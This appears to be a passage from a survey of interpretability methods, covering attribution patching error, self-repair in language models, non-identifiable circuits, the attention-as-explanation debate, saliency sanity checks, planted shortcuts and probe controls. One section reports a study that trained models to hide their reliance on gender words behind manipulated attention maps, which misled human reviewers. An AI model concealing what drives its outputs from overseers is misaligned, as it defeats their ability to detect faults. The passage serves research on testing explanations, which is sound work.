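Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model as often as it takes to answer it. Suppose the question is whether moving one feature by up to $\delta$ can change the output by $\varepsilon$, and suppose the output never changes faster than $L$ per unit. The user tries $n$ random values in the range and concludes that the model depends on the feature if any of them changes the output by more than $\varepsilon$. This rule never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

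$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate it at about 20,000 for ten features.

Many debugging questions are narrower than this. Running the model once, deterministically, without a suspect paragraph shows whether it still gives the wrong date, and the answer is exact for that deletion in that prompt. It is harder to choose what to delete from a prompt of thousands of tokens, and scores can help with that choice even if they are too unreliable to answer the question on their own.

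### Saturation and the error in attribution patching

The earlier example of a function that rises to 1 and then stays flat can be written with a single ReLU unit:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

At $x = 2$ the unit is off, so the gradient is zero and does not reflect the drop from 1 to 0. The mistake is using a gradient, which is correct for small changes, to predict the effect of a large one.

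Attribution patching takes the same risk when it multiplies the change in a component's activation by the slope. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed how large the resulting error is. If $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $L$ now stands for the output measure, the true effect of the patch is

$$c(n) = \nabla L \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

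Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term of the Taylor expansion of $L$, so it ignores curvature, which is given by $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ with respect to the activation. $H$ depends on everything the network does after the patched component, but earlier corrections used the curvature of the activation function at the component itself. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting with the local curvature produced errors above 750%.

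The second-order correction requires $\delta^\top H \delta$, which can be computed by differentiating $\nabla L \cdot \delta$. This takes one more backward pass and avoids building the full matrix $H$. The reliability score is the absolute value of the ratio of the second-order term to the first-order term. If it is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

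When $\delta$ is large, the correction can overshoot. In that case, Zhang and Wang divide the change into equal steps and recompute both derivatives at each step. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
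| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a larger number | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling a fact | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The correction works well on the naming task in most models, but one step doubles the error in Pythia-410M. It hardly helps on factual recall, where the errors are large enough to change the ranking of the most important components.

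The ReLU example shows why a single step can fail. At $x = 2$ the second derivative is zero as well, so the one-step correction changes nothing. Five steps from 2 to 0 meet slopes of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, which gives a drop of 0.8 against the true drop of 1. (The kink in a ReLU falls outside the smoothness assumption behind Zhang and Wang's error bounds, although the smoother activation functions in many language models satisfy it.)

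The reliability score also flags many sound estimates. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. Both the score and the correction need extra backward passes for each component, whereas exact patching needs one forward pass. An engineer with only a few suspect components may therefore be better off patching them exactly.

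### Redundancy and self-repair

Even the exact effect of removing one component can mislead. Let $f = \max(a, b)$ with $a = b = 1$. Setting either input alone to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 reduces it to 0. A pruner that measures each removal separately gives both inputs a score of 0 and cuts both. If it recomputes the scores after the first cut, as Mozer and Smolensky did, the remaining input scores 1 and is kept.

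An engineer can make the same mistake in debugging. If two retrieved documents contain the same outdated date, deleting only one leaves the wrong answer in place, and the engineer may conclude that neither document caused it.

SHAP avoids giving both inputs zero. Whichever input is added first accounts for the whole rise from 0 to 1, so averaging over both orders gives each a score of 0.5. But the inputs to $(a + b)/2$ get the same scores, and there removing one input halves the output. The scores therefore don't show whether either input is enough on its own or each contributes half the output. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves both a related limit for simple functions with one group of correlated features and a positive result for methods that score features in groups. In the example, a single score of 1 for the pair would be correct.

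Language models have backups too. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements, such as which sport a named player plays. They measured each layer's importance by how much its output directly added to the logit of the top token, and by how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. They had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

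After McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, later layers compensated. A later attention layer added more to the top token's logit than it had in the intact model, and some late feed-forward layers, which normally push that logit down, pushed it down less. On average, the compensation was only partial. It occurred even though training had never switched parts of the model off at random, which might have taught it to cope with missing parts.

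This backup is harder to find than the one in $\max(a, b)$. Inspecting the intact model would not reveal it, because the later layer contributes more only once the earlier one is removed. Pruning both layers may therefore do more damage than the two separate measurements predict.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence allows only one value for it. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) showed that attention weights are not identifiable from a head's output when the text has more tokens than the head's dimension, which is the length of its value vectors. Suppose three tokens have the one-dimensional values 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5. A heat map would highlight the middle token for the first set of weights and leave it blank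 for the second, even though the rest of the model receives the same number.

Anyone with the model can still read off the weights it computed, but some of the differences between those weights had no effect on the output. Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which removes the part of the weights that the output does not depend on. In the example, both sets reduce to 0, 0.2 and 0.4. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) points out that the resulting weights no longer add up to one, and proposes a different projection that keeps their sum at one.

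*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that Brunner and colleagues did not account for how a head produces its weights. A head computes them from queries and keys, so it may be unable to produce some of the alternative weights that would give the same output. According to that paper, identifiability depends heavily on the size of the key vectors. The objection narrows the set of alternatives, but it does not establish that a large weight is evidence of a large effect.

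Circuits have a similar problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself, and 85 of them got every answer right. On average, they found 536 consistent ways to read the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

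The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but no network had only one reading. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

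Some of these circuits may differ only by a connection that has little effect, so the counts probably overstate the number of truly different accounts. The networks were also all far simpler than a language model. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

Having many valid circuits helps with compression because any one of them is sufficient. In debugging, an engineer may find and disable one valid circuit for a fault but leave another that produces the same fault.

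*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, uses a case much like $\max(a, b)$ to show how a better test can rule out candidate circuits. A model copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. If an analyst sets $B$ to 0, $A$ alone reproduces every output, and vice versa. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between them. But if the analyst sets $A$ to 1 while the input is 0, the full model outputs 1, and the circuit with only $B$ wrongly predicts 0. The equivalent test on $B$ eliminates the circuit with only $A$, leaving only the circuit with both nodes. The paper treats the Hydra effect as another case of several individually sufficient pathways, and includes the caveat that in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate them.

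### Explanations as statistical estimates

The position paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

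*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that explanations of neural networks need statistical safeguards, because several kinds of method return plausible results even on networks with random weights. The paper treats an explanation as an estimate from a limited sample of runs. It recommends that researchers state which questions the explanation must answer, which forms of explanation they allowed, and how they measure the mismatch between the explanation and the network. They should then report the uncertainty and compare the result with a stated alternative, such as the same architecture with random weights. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them.

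The comparison with random networks works as follows. The researcher applies the method to the real network and to $B$ randomised copies, and counts the number $k$ of copies that score at least as well as the real one. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

In one test from the paper, probes read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, an older and much smaller language model. The probes did much better than random guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, they beat the randomised copies only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the token vectors and is preserved by random layers. Comparing a model with randomised copies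 isolates what training added, which an engineer needs to know to find where the model computes something.

A random network is a weak baseline, as the paper acknowledges. Beating it shows that the method detected something training had produced, but a different explanation of the trained model might fit equally well. More data does not settle whether one does, and in the two-node example only a new kind of intervention did.

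Other researchers accept the statistical view without the causal part. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) treats explanation methods as statistics that summarise a complicated function, each of which should answer an intuitive question about that function. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not dispute this approach for describing how a model behaves, but argues that a summary of ordinary runs cannot establish a claim such as "this component carries out this step", because that claim is about what would happen under an intervention.

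Even if an explanation only has to be useful, as an engineer might argue, a test of usefulness can also produce false positives if it has no control. The position paper makes this point while sharing the engineer's practical aim. For compression, a natural control is removing the same number of parts at random. For debugging, it is deleting a low-scoring passage, as in the diagnostic procedure described earlier.

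## Tests of attention and input attributions, alone and in engineers' hands

An engineer who already suspects a fault, for example that a medical classifier relies on the hospital's tag on an X-ray instead of the bone, wants an explanation to confirm it or rule it out. An engineer with no particular fault in mind hopes the explanation will reveal a cause nobody had considered. In experiments on attention weights and attribution scores, the results differ between these two uses, and finding an unsuspected fault has proved much harder.

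### The dispute over attention weights

By 2019 many papers treated attention weights as an explanation. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) gives a typical case in which a question-answering model puts its largest attention weight on "garden" in "John travelled to the garden", and a reader concludes that this word was crucial to the answer.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that inference. Their main models were LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word and updates a running state. One attention layer averaged the states of all the words, and a final layer made the prediction. Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention and compared that ranking with rankings by gradient and by how much the output changed when they deleted each word. They used a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated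 ones. On film reviews, attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with deletions. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, the correlation with gradients was 0.13 or lower. When they replaced the LSTM with a simpler encoder that processed every word on its own, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are not a gold standard. The many unimportant words in a text can also add noise to a rank correlation. But gradients and deletions generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, and noise alone would not explain that difference.

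Their other experiments changed only the model's attention weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01, and found them for many texts. For one negative film review, the original heat map highlighted "waste" and the substitute highlighted "was", yet the predictions were practically the same. An exception was a set of hospital notes in which a few words were enough to identify a diagnosis of diabetes. For these notes, moving the attention to other words did change the prediction.

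Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero in trained classifiers, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Removing the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of documents neither removal changed the class, even in models whose attention covered only a handful of sentences. They then ranked the weights by attention or by gradient and removed them in order, highest first, until the class changed. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the reverse. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

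Both papers point to the step before attention. By the time the model applies the attention weights, the state at the position of "garden" also contains information about other words, so a large weight on that position is not necessarily a large weight on the word itself.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the substitute attention weights, which Jain and Wallace had made up separately for each text and no trained model had produced. A model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all its others. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

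They began with a control that the earlier work lacked, a model whose attention weights they fixed at equal values. On one set of news articles, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960. The model hardly needed attention there, so the dataset was unsuitable for testing whether attention explains anything. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the model with eight random seeds to measure how much attention varies with the seed alone. It varied widely for notes without the diagnosis, which makes the substitute attention weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes less striking.

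Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to copy the original predictions while moving their attention as far away as possible. This worked, though the attention could not move as far as when Jain and Wallace altered it for each text separately. To compare the new weights with the originals, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave both to a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the altered ones. On notes about anaemia, the altered weights did just as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that trained attention captures something real about which words matter, but that anyone looking for a single faithful explanation should be cautious.

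Their last test is weaker evidence for debugging than it seems. It shows that the weights pick out words that help a different network do the task. An engineer needs to know which words the model being debugged used, and a faulty model may well use other words.

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to hide what they relied on. They added a penalty to the training objective,

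$$-\lambda \log(1 - A)$$

where $A$ is the share of attention on a list of forbidden words and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, with data selected so that gender was a useful clue. BERT reached 97.2% accuracy with the gender words in the text and 95.0% without them. Under the penalty, its average attention on those words fell from 13.9% to less than 0.001%, and its accuracy stayed at 97.2%. In a task that depended almost entirely on pronouns, it kept 99.9% accuracy with almost no attention on them, against 72.8% when Pruthi and colleagues took the pronouns out.

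An LSTM could do this because its running state had already copied the information to neighbouring positions. When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on the pronouns to exactly zero after training, the LSTM still classified over 99% of the texts correctly.

They also showed three graduate students heat maps for 50 predictions under each scheme and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students answered yes for 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and for none with manipulated attention. The sample was very small, although the students agreed almost perfectly. Even though the question named gender, the manipulated maps led them to conclude that it had no influence. Developers debugging their own model do not usually face deliberate concealment, but ordinary models also move information between positions, so low attention on a suspected word is weak evidence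 that the model ignored it.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why a developer who wants faithful scores for input words should use attention when other methods exist for that purpose. Later work on larger models still uses attention, but combines it with gradients. In the comparison on Llama 2 by Achtibat and colleagues, attention weighted by gradients came second only to AttnLRP. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes another such method, Grad-ELLM. The earlier objection to raw attention weights applies at least as much to these larger models, since they mix information between positions in every layer.

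### Heat maps that outlast the model

Attribution methods can also produce convincing maps that reveal nothing about the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two checks and ran them on image classifiers. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. The explanation should change markedly, because this erases what the model learned. The second trains a model on randomly assigned labels. Its explanations should no longer highlight the features that matter for the real task.

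The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that plain gradient maps changed a great deal when the weights were randomized, as did maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image. With gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible throughout the randomization. This is partly because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel value, so the image remains visible whatever the model computes. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which needs neither a model nor training data, and consider methods that fail the checks unfit for debugging.

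Passing the weight check is only a minimum requirement, because a map that changes when the weights do may still be wrong about the trained model. But an engineer can run the check on almost any model, in the same way as the comparison with randomised copies described earlier, and it exposes a failure that the engineer would miss by looking only at maps of the trained model.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) sorts faults by whether they come from the training data, the model or the inputs it receives in use, and tests attributions on each, again with images. In some settings, a model's attribution map for an image unlike anything in its training data looked much like the map from a model trained on that kind of image. An engineer who judged by how the map looked would not notice that the model hadn't been trained on such images.

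### A hospital tag that nobody mentioned

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) give the clearest test of the difference between suspected and unsuspected faults. They trained image models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted a false clue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in one class of the training images. To check whether a model relied on the clue, they added it to images from other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class that had carried it in training. They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10%.

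They then computed maps with four gradient-based methods and scored how similar each was to the ideal map, which would highlight only the clue. On their scale, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 is high. For faulty models on hand X-rays with the tag, the scores ran from 0.65 to 0.81, so the methods showed a fault that the user had reason to look for. But maps from sound models, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61, and on the dog photographs the sound models' maps scored as high as 0.73 to 0.81. Guided backpropagation was the best method at finding the tag, but it also gave some of the most convincing false alarms. None of the methods reliably showed the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

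A heat map that highlights a tag therefore does not confirm that the model uses the tag. Adebayo and colleagues tested this better by adding the tag and checking whether the prediction changed. Any engineer who suspects that a model uses a particular clue, and can add or remove that clue, can run the same test without a model explanation.

To imitate an engineer who suspects nothing, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of faulty and sound models on ordinary images without the clue. They concluded that the maps gave no reliable warning. This is somewhat debatable, because the two models' maps did differ. For three of the four methods, their similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak on the study's own scale. But an engineer with a single model has no sound model to compare it with, and a difference would not show which model was at fault or why. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*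 (2022) disputes Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown false clues. It proposes a measure of this ability that can be used to compare all types of explanation.

### Word shortcuts planted in text classifiers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted faults in text. They took two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, and added synthetic examples, amounting to 20% of the original data, in which special tokens determined the label. They used three kinds of shortcut:

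- A single token gives the label by its presence.
- A token gives the label only if a certain other token is also in the text.
- Two tokens give the label by the order in which they appear.

The more complex kinds imitate real faults. Earlier researchers had found that BERT classifiers trained on film reviews largely ignored the rest of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", in which the "3" means nothing on its own.

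Before testing any explanation, Bastings and colleagues verified that the models had learned the shortcuts. On new synthetic texts, these models were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained only on the original data were right half the time, no better than chance. The researchers therefore knew which tokens a correct explanation should rank highest. They measured precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut, using the top token for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others.

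They compared gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME. LIME hides random words in many copies of the text, records the model's predictions and fits a simple linear model to them. The table gives the range of precision over the three datasets. For these results, the gradient score is the length of the gradient vector, and LIME uses 3,000 altered copies. Integrated gradients uses a baseline of mask tokens for BERT and zeros for the LSTM.

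| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 |
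| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |

The simplest score was clearly the best for BERT, although other researchers had dismissed it because it cannot show whether a word counted for or against the label. On the LSTM, the same score usually found only one token of a two-token shortcut. Gradient times input had perfect precision for single tokens on the LSTM but did poorly on BERT. A method that did well on one shortcut or model therefore did not necessarily do well on another.

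Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient vector instead of taking its length cut the precision from nearly 1 to between 0.34 and 0.46. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this explains why another team, which used the average, found single-token shortcuts only 12% to 13% of the time. For integrated gradients on BERT, the choice of baseline made a large difference, but increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made hardly any.

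An engineer who runs several methods on one text will therefore often get conflicting maps. In a film review that Bastings and colleagues show, BERT's gradient length gave the name "eastwood" the highest score of all the words, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in between. A developer who suspected that the model had linked certain names to a label could find evidence for and against this in the scores. A vote among the methods would not resolve the conflict, because most of them were often wrong in the planted tests on BERT. The developer would do better to test the methods on a copy of the model with a planted shortcut of the suspected kind, as Bastings and colleagues recommend, or to replace the name and see whether the prediction changes.

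These tests come closer than the image tests to exposing an unsuspected fault, since a method with high precision ranks the shortcut tokens at the top whether or not the engineer knows about them. The engineer still has to recognise them as a fault, which is easier when they are artificial symbols, like the planted tokens, than when they are common names or ordinary words that the model could reasonably use. The measure also counts only hits, so it does not show how often a method would rank a harmless word at the top for a model without a shortcut. The image methods did badly on such false alarms.

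### Erasure tests on large language models

Bastings and colleagues tested binary classifiers and warn that the results may differ for models of another size or design. Researchers testing attributions on larger models have instead relied on erasure, the kind of test that Jacovi and Goldberg recommend. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses erasure on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of up to 32 billion parameters. It blanks out either the highest-scoring tokens or all the others, and measures how far the probability of the model's answer falls.

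*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) used erasure to compare two ways of scoring the prompt. One scores it separately for each generated token, and the other builds a graph that also follows influence through the text the model has already generated. On Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 8 billion parameters, the graph method was more faithful in all 40 comparisons across two datasets, by an average of 11%. On mathematical problems, with two smaller models included, the average gain was 16%. The result fits the earlier example of an invented fact in a summary, where the source document received little of the score.

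Erasure tests have weaknesses that planted faults avoid. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* shows that a method can do better on such a test only because more of the text is left in place. If attribution scores decide how much of each token is kept, a method that gives every token a high score keeps nearly the whole prompt, so the answer stays the same. The paper therefore compares methods only when they retain the same amount. Under that rule, some methods picked a small set of tokens that was enough for the answer, while others spread their scores over many tokens without selecting much.

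*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) raises a different objection. It argues that a faithful score must predict the effect of an intervention, and that the intervention must produce an input like those in the model's training data. Gradients fail the first requirement because they describe small changes, while people test them by deleting whole words. Deletion and masking fail the second because an ordinary model is not trained on text with blanks in it. The probability may then fall because the input is unusual, not because an important word is missing.

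What a model learned in training also complicates deletion tests in which it writes a new text after each deletion. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* found, in tests on biographies, that removing the sentences identified as decisive had a limited effect for every method, since models can write plausible text from what they learned in training. A sentence may have shaped the original answer even though the model can produce much the same answer without it.

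These results support using newer attribution methods to choose which part of a long prompt to test first. They do not show how often the top-ranked parts include the cause of an actual error. The verb-form test by Arras and colleagues, described earlier, came closer to comparing attributions with a known answer, but it checked whether a method finds the normal cause of a correct choice, which an engineer would have guessed.

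### Engineers with explanations in front of them

*Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers of news recommendation systems, also reviews earlier studies of people who build models. Bhatt and colleagues found that engineers use explanation tools mainly for debugging and model development. Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists often trust these tools too much and misuse them. Brachman and colleagues found that even among engineers, the kind of explanation a person needs depends on their background and goals.

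Studies of tools for language models have mostly recorded opinions. *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (2025) asked practitioners about a tool that links generated code to parts of the model's input. Of those who answered, 89% thought it could be useful for fine-tuning a model, but only 56% thought so for debugging, and 22% disagreed. These figures measure how useful people expected the tool to be, not how many faults they found by using it. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents another analysis tool and acknowledges that its user study collected only subjective ratings from short sessions. It leaves longer professional use to future work.

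In *Useful but Unwieldy*, Catalan, Dizon and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed 36 software engineers who work with coding agents. The engineers considered the agent's written reasoning indispensable for checking and trusting its work. That reasoning is the model's own explanation of its work, so the study provides no evidence about attributions, but it shows how readily engineers come to depend on explanations whose faithfulness they have not tested.

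*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) also measured trust. Even on tasks chosen because attention agrees well with other measures of importance, attention did not improve participants' trust in the model or their reliance on it. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that even tests built around debugging may not carry over to real work, and proposes a shared collection of misleading datasets and faulty models for testing explanations.

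The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues did show people faulty models. Its 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether they would recommend using each of several dog-breed classifiers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible false clues. Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images that most influenced the prediction, or scores from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a prediction depends on a user-defined concept. The table gives the median ratings.

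| Participants saw | No warning, sound model | No warning, faulty model | Warning, sound model | Warning, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, no explanation led participants to reject the faulty model. Those who saw the maps or concept scores gave it a median rating of 3, against 4 for those who saw only predictions, but 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop a release. Participants with SmoothGrad maps gave it a median of 3 with or without a warning. Among those who were warned, only participants with TCAV scores rejected the model. TCAV can report on a tag or a pattern of stripes only after someone has defined it as a concept, so the one method that led participants to reject the model depended on someone having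 thought of the fault beforehand.

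## Tests of probes and learned features on known and hidden faults

A probe can only detect a property that someone has already thought of and labelled, as was true of TCAV in the dog-breed study. Learned features need no labels, so researchers hoped they would also reveal faults that nobody had suspected. Before acting on a probe or feature, an engineer needs to know whether the model uses the property it detects and whether a simpler method would have found the same fault.

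### What a probe learns by itself

A large enough probe can learn the labelling task from its training examples instead of reading the answer from the model's states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For part-of-speech tagging, they made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 real tags at random. A word kept its random tag wherever it appeared. These tags follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The measure is

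$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On states from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly and scored 71.2% on the control task, giving a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, for a selectivity of 4.5. This probe could memorise almost any set of tags, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6, with accuracy at 97.2%. Dropout, the most common way of keeping probes simple, did not reliably improve selectivity.

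The difference between accuracy and selectivity matters to an engineer who uses probes to decide which layer to examine. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

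*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a model's states cannot contain the random labels. Each random tag depends only on the word, and the states carry information about the word, so a high control score does not reflect only the probe's own memory. The paper's prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had shown the opposite.

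A control also has to preserve any shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

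*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the model's states actually encode the property. The model may still not use that property.

### Information the model never needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, they used only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. They then trained a probe to tell past from present in other sentences, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. For one of their LSTM-based models, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a probe on the same kind of model trained on an equal amount of ordinary data.

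Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, but it remained above chance and about the same whether or not tense was useful.

They also built an artificial task in which a model had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. This letter had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Models with smaller internal states kept less of this information. A developer who finds an applicant's gender in the internal states of a CV-screening model has therefore not shown that the model uses gender to decide.

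### Tests by removal

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied the removal test mentioned earlier to BERT's states just before the model predicts a word. They trained a linear probe for the property, took the direction $w$ that the probe relied on, and removed that direction from every state:

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Then they trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the procedure until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

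A probe detected whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the most common answer. Removing this information left BERT's word prediction accuracy at 94%. A probe for broad parts of speech reached 92%, but removing that information cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions cut it to 89.7%. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between the probe's accuracy and the drop in word prediction accuracy after removal, although six points are too few to rule one out.

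The result for phrases applies only to the last step of the computation. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer use them by the end. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find.

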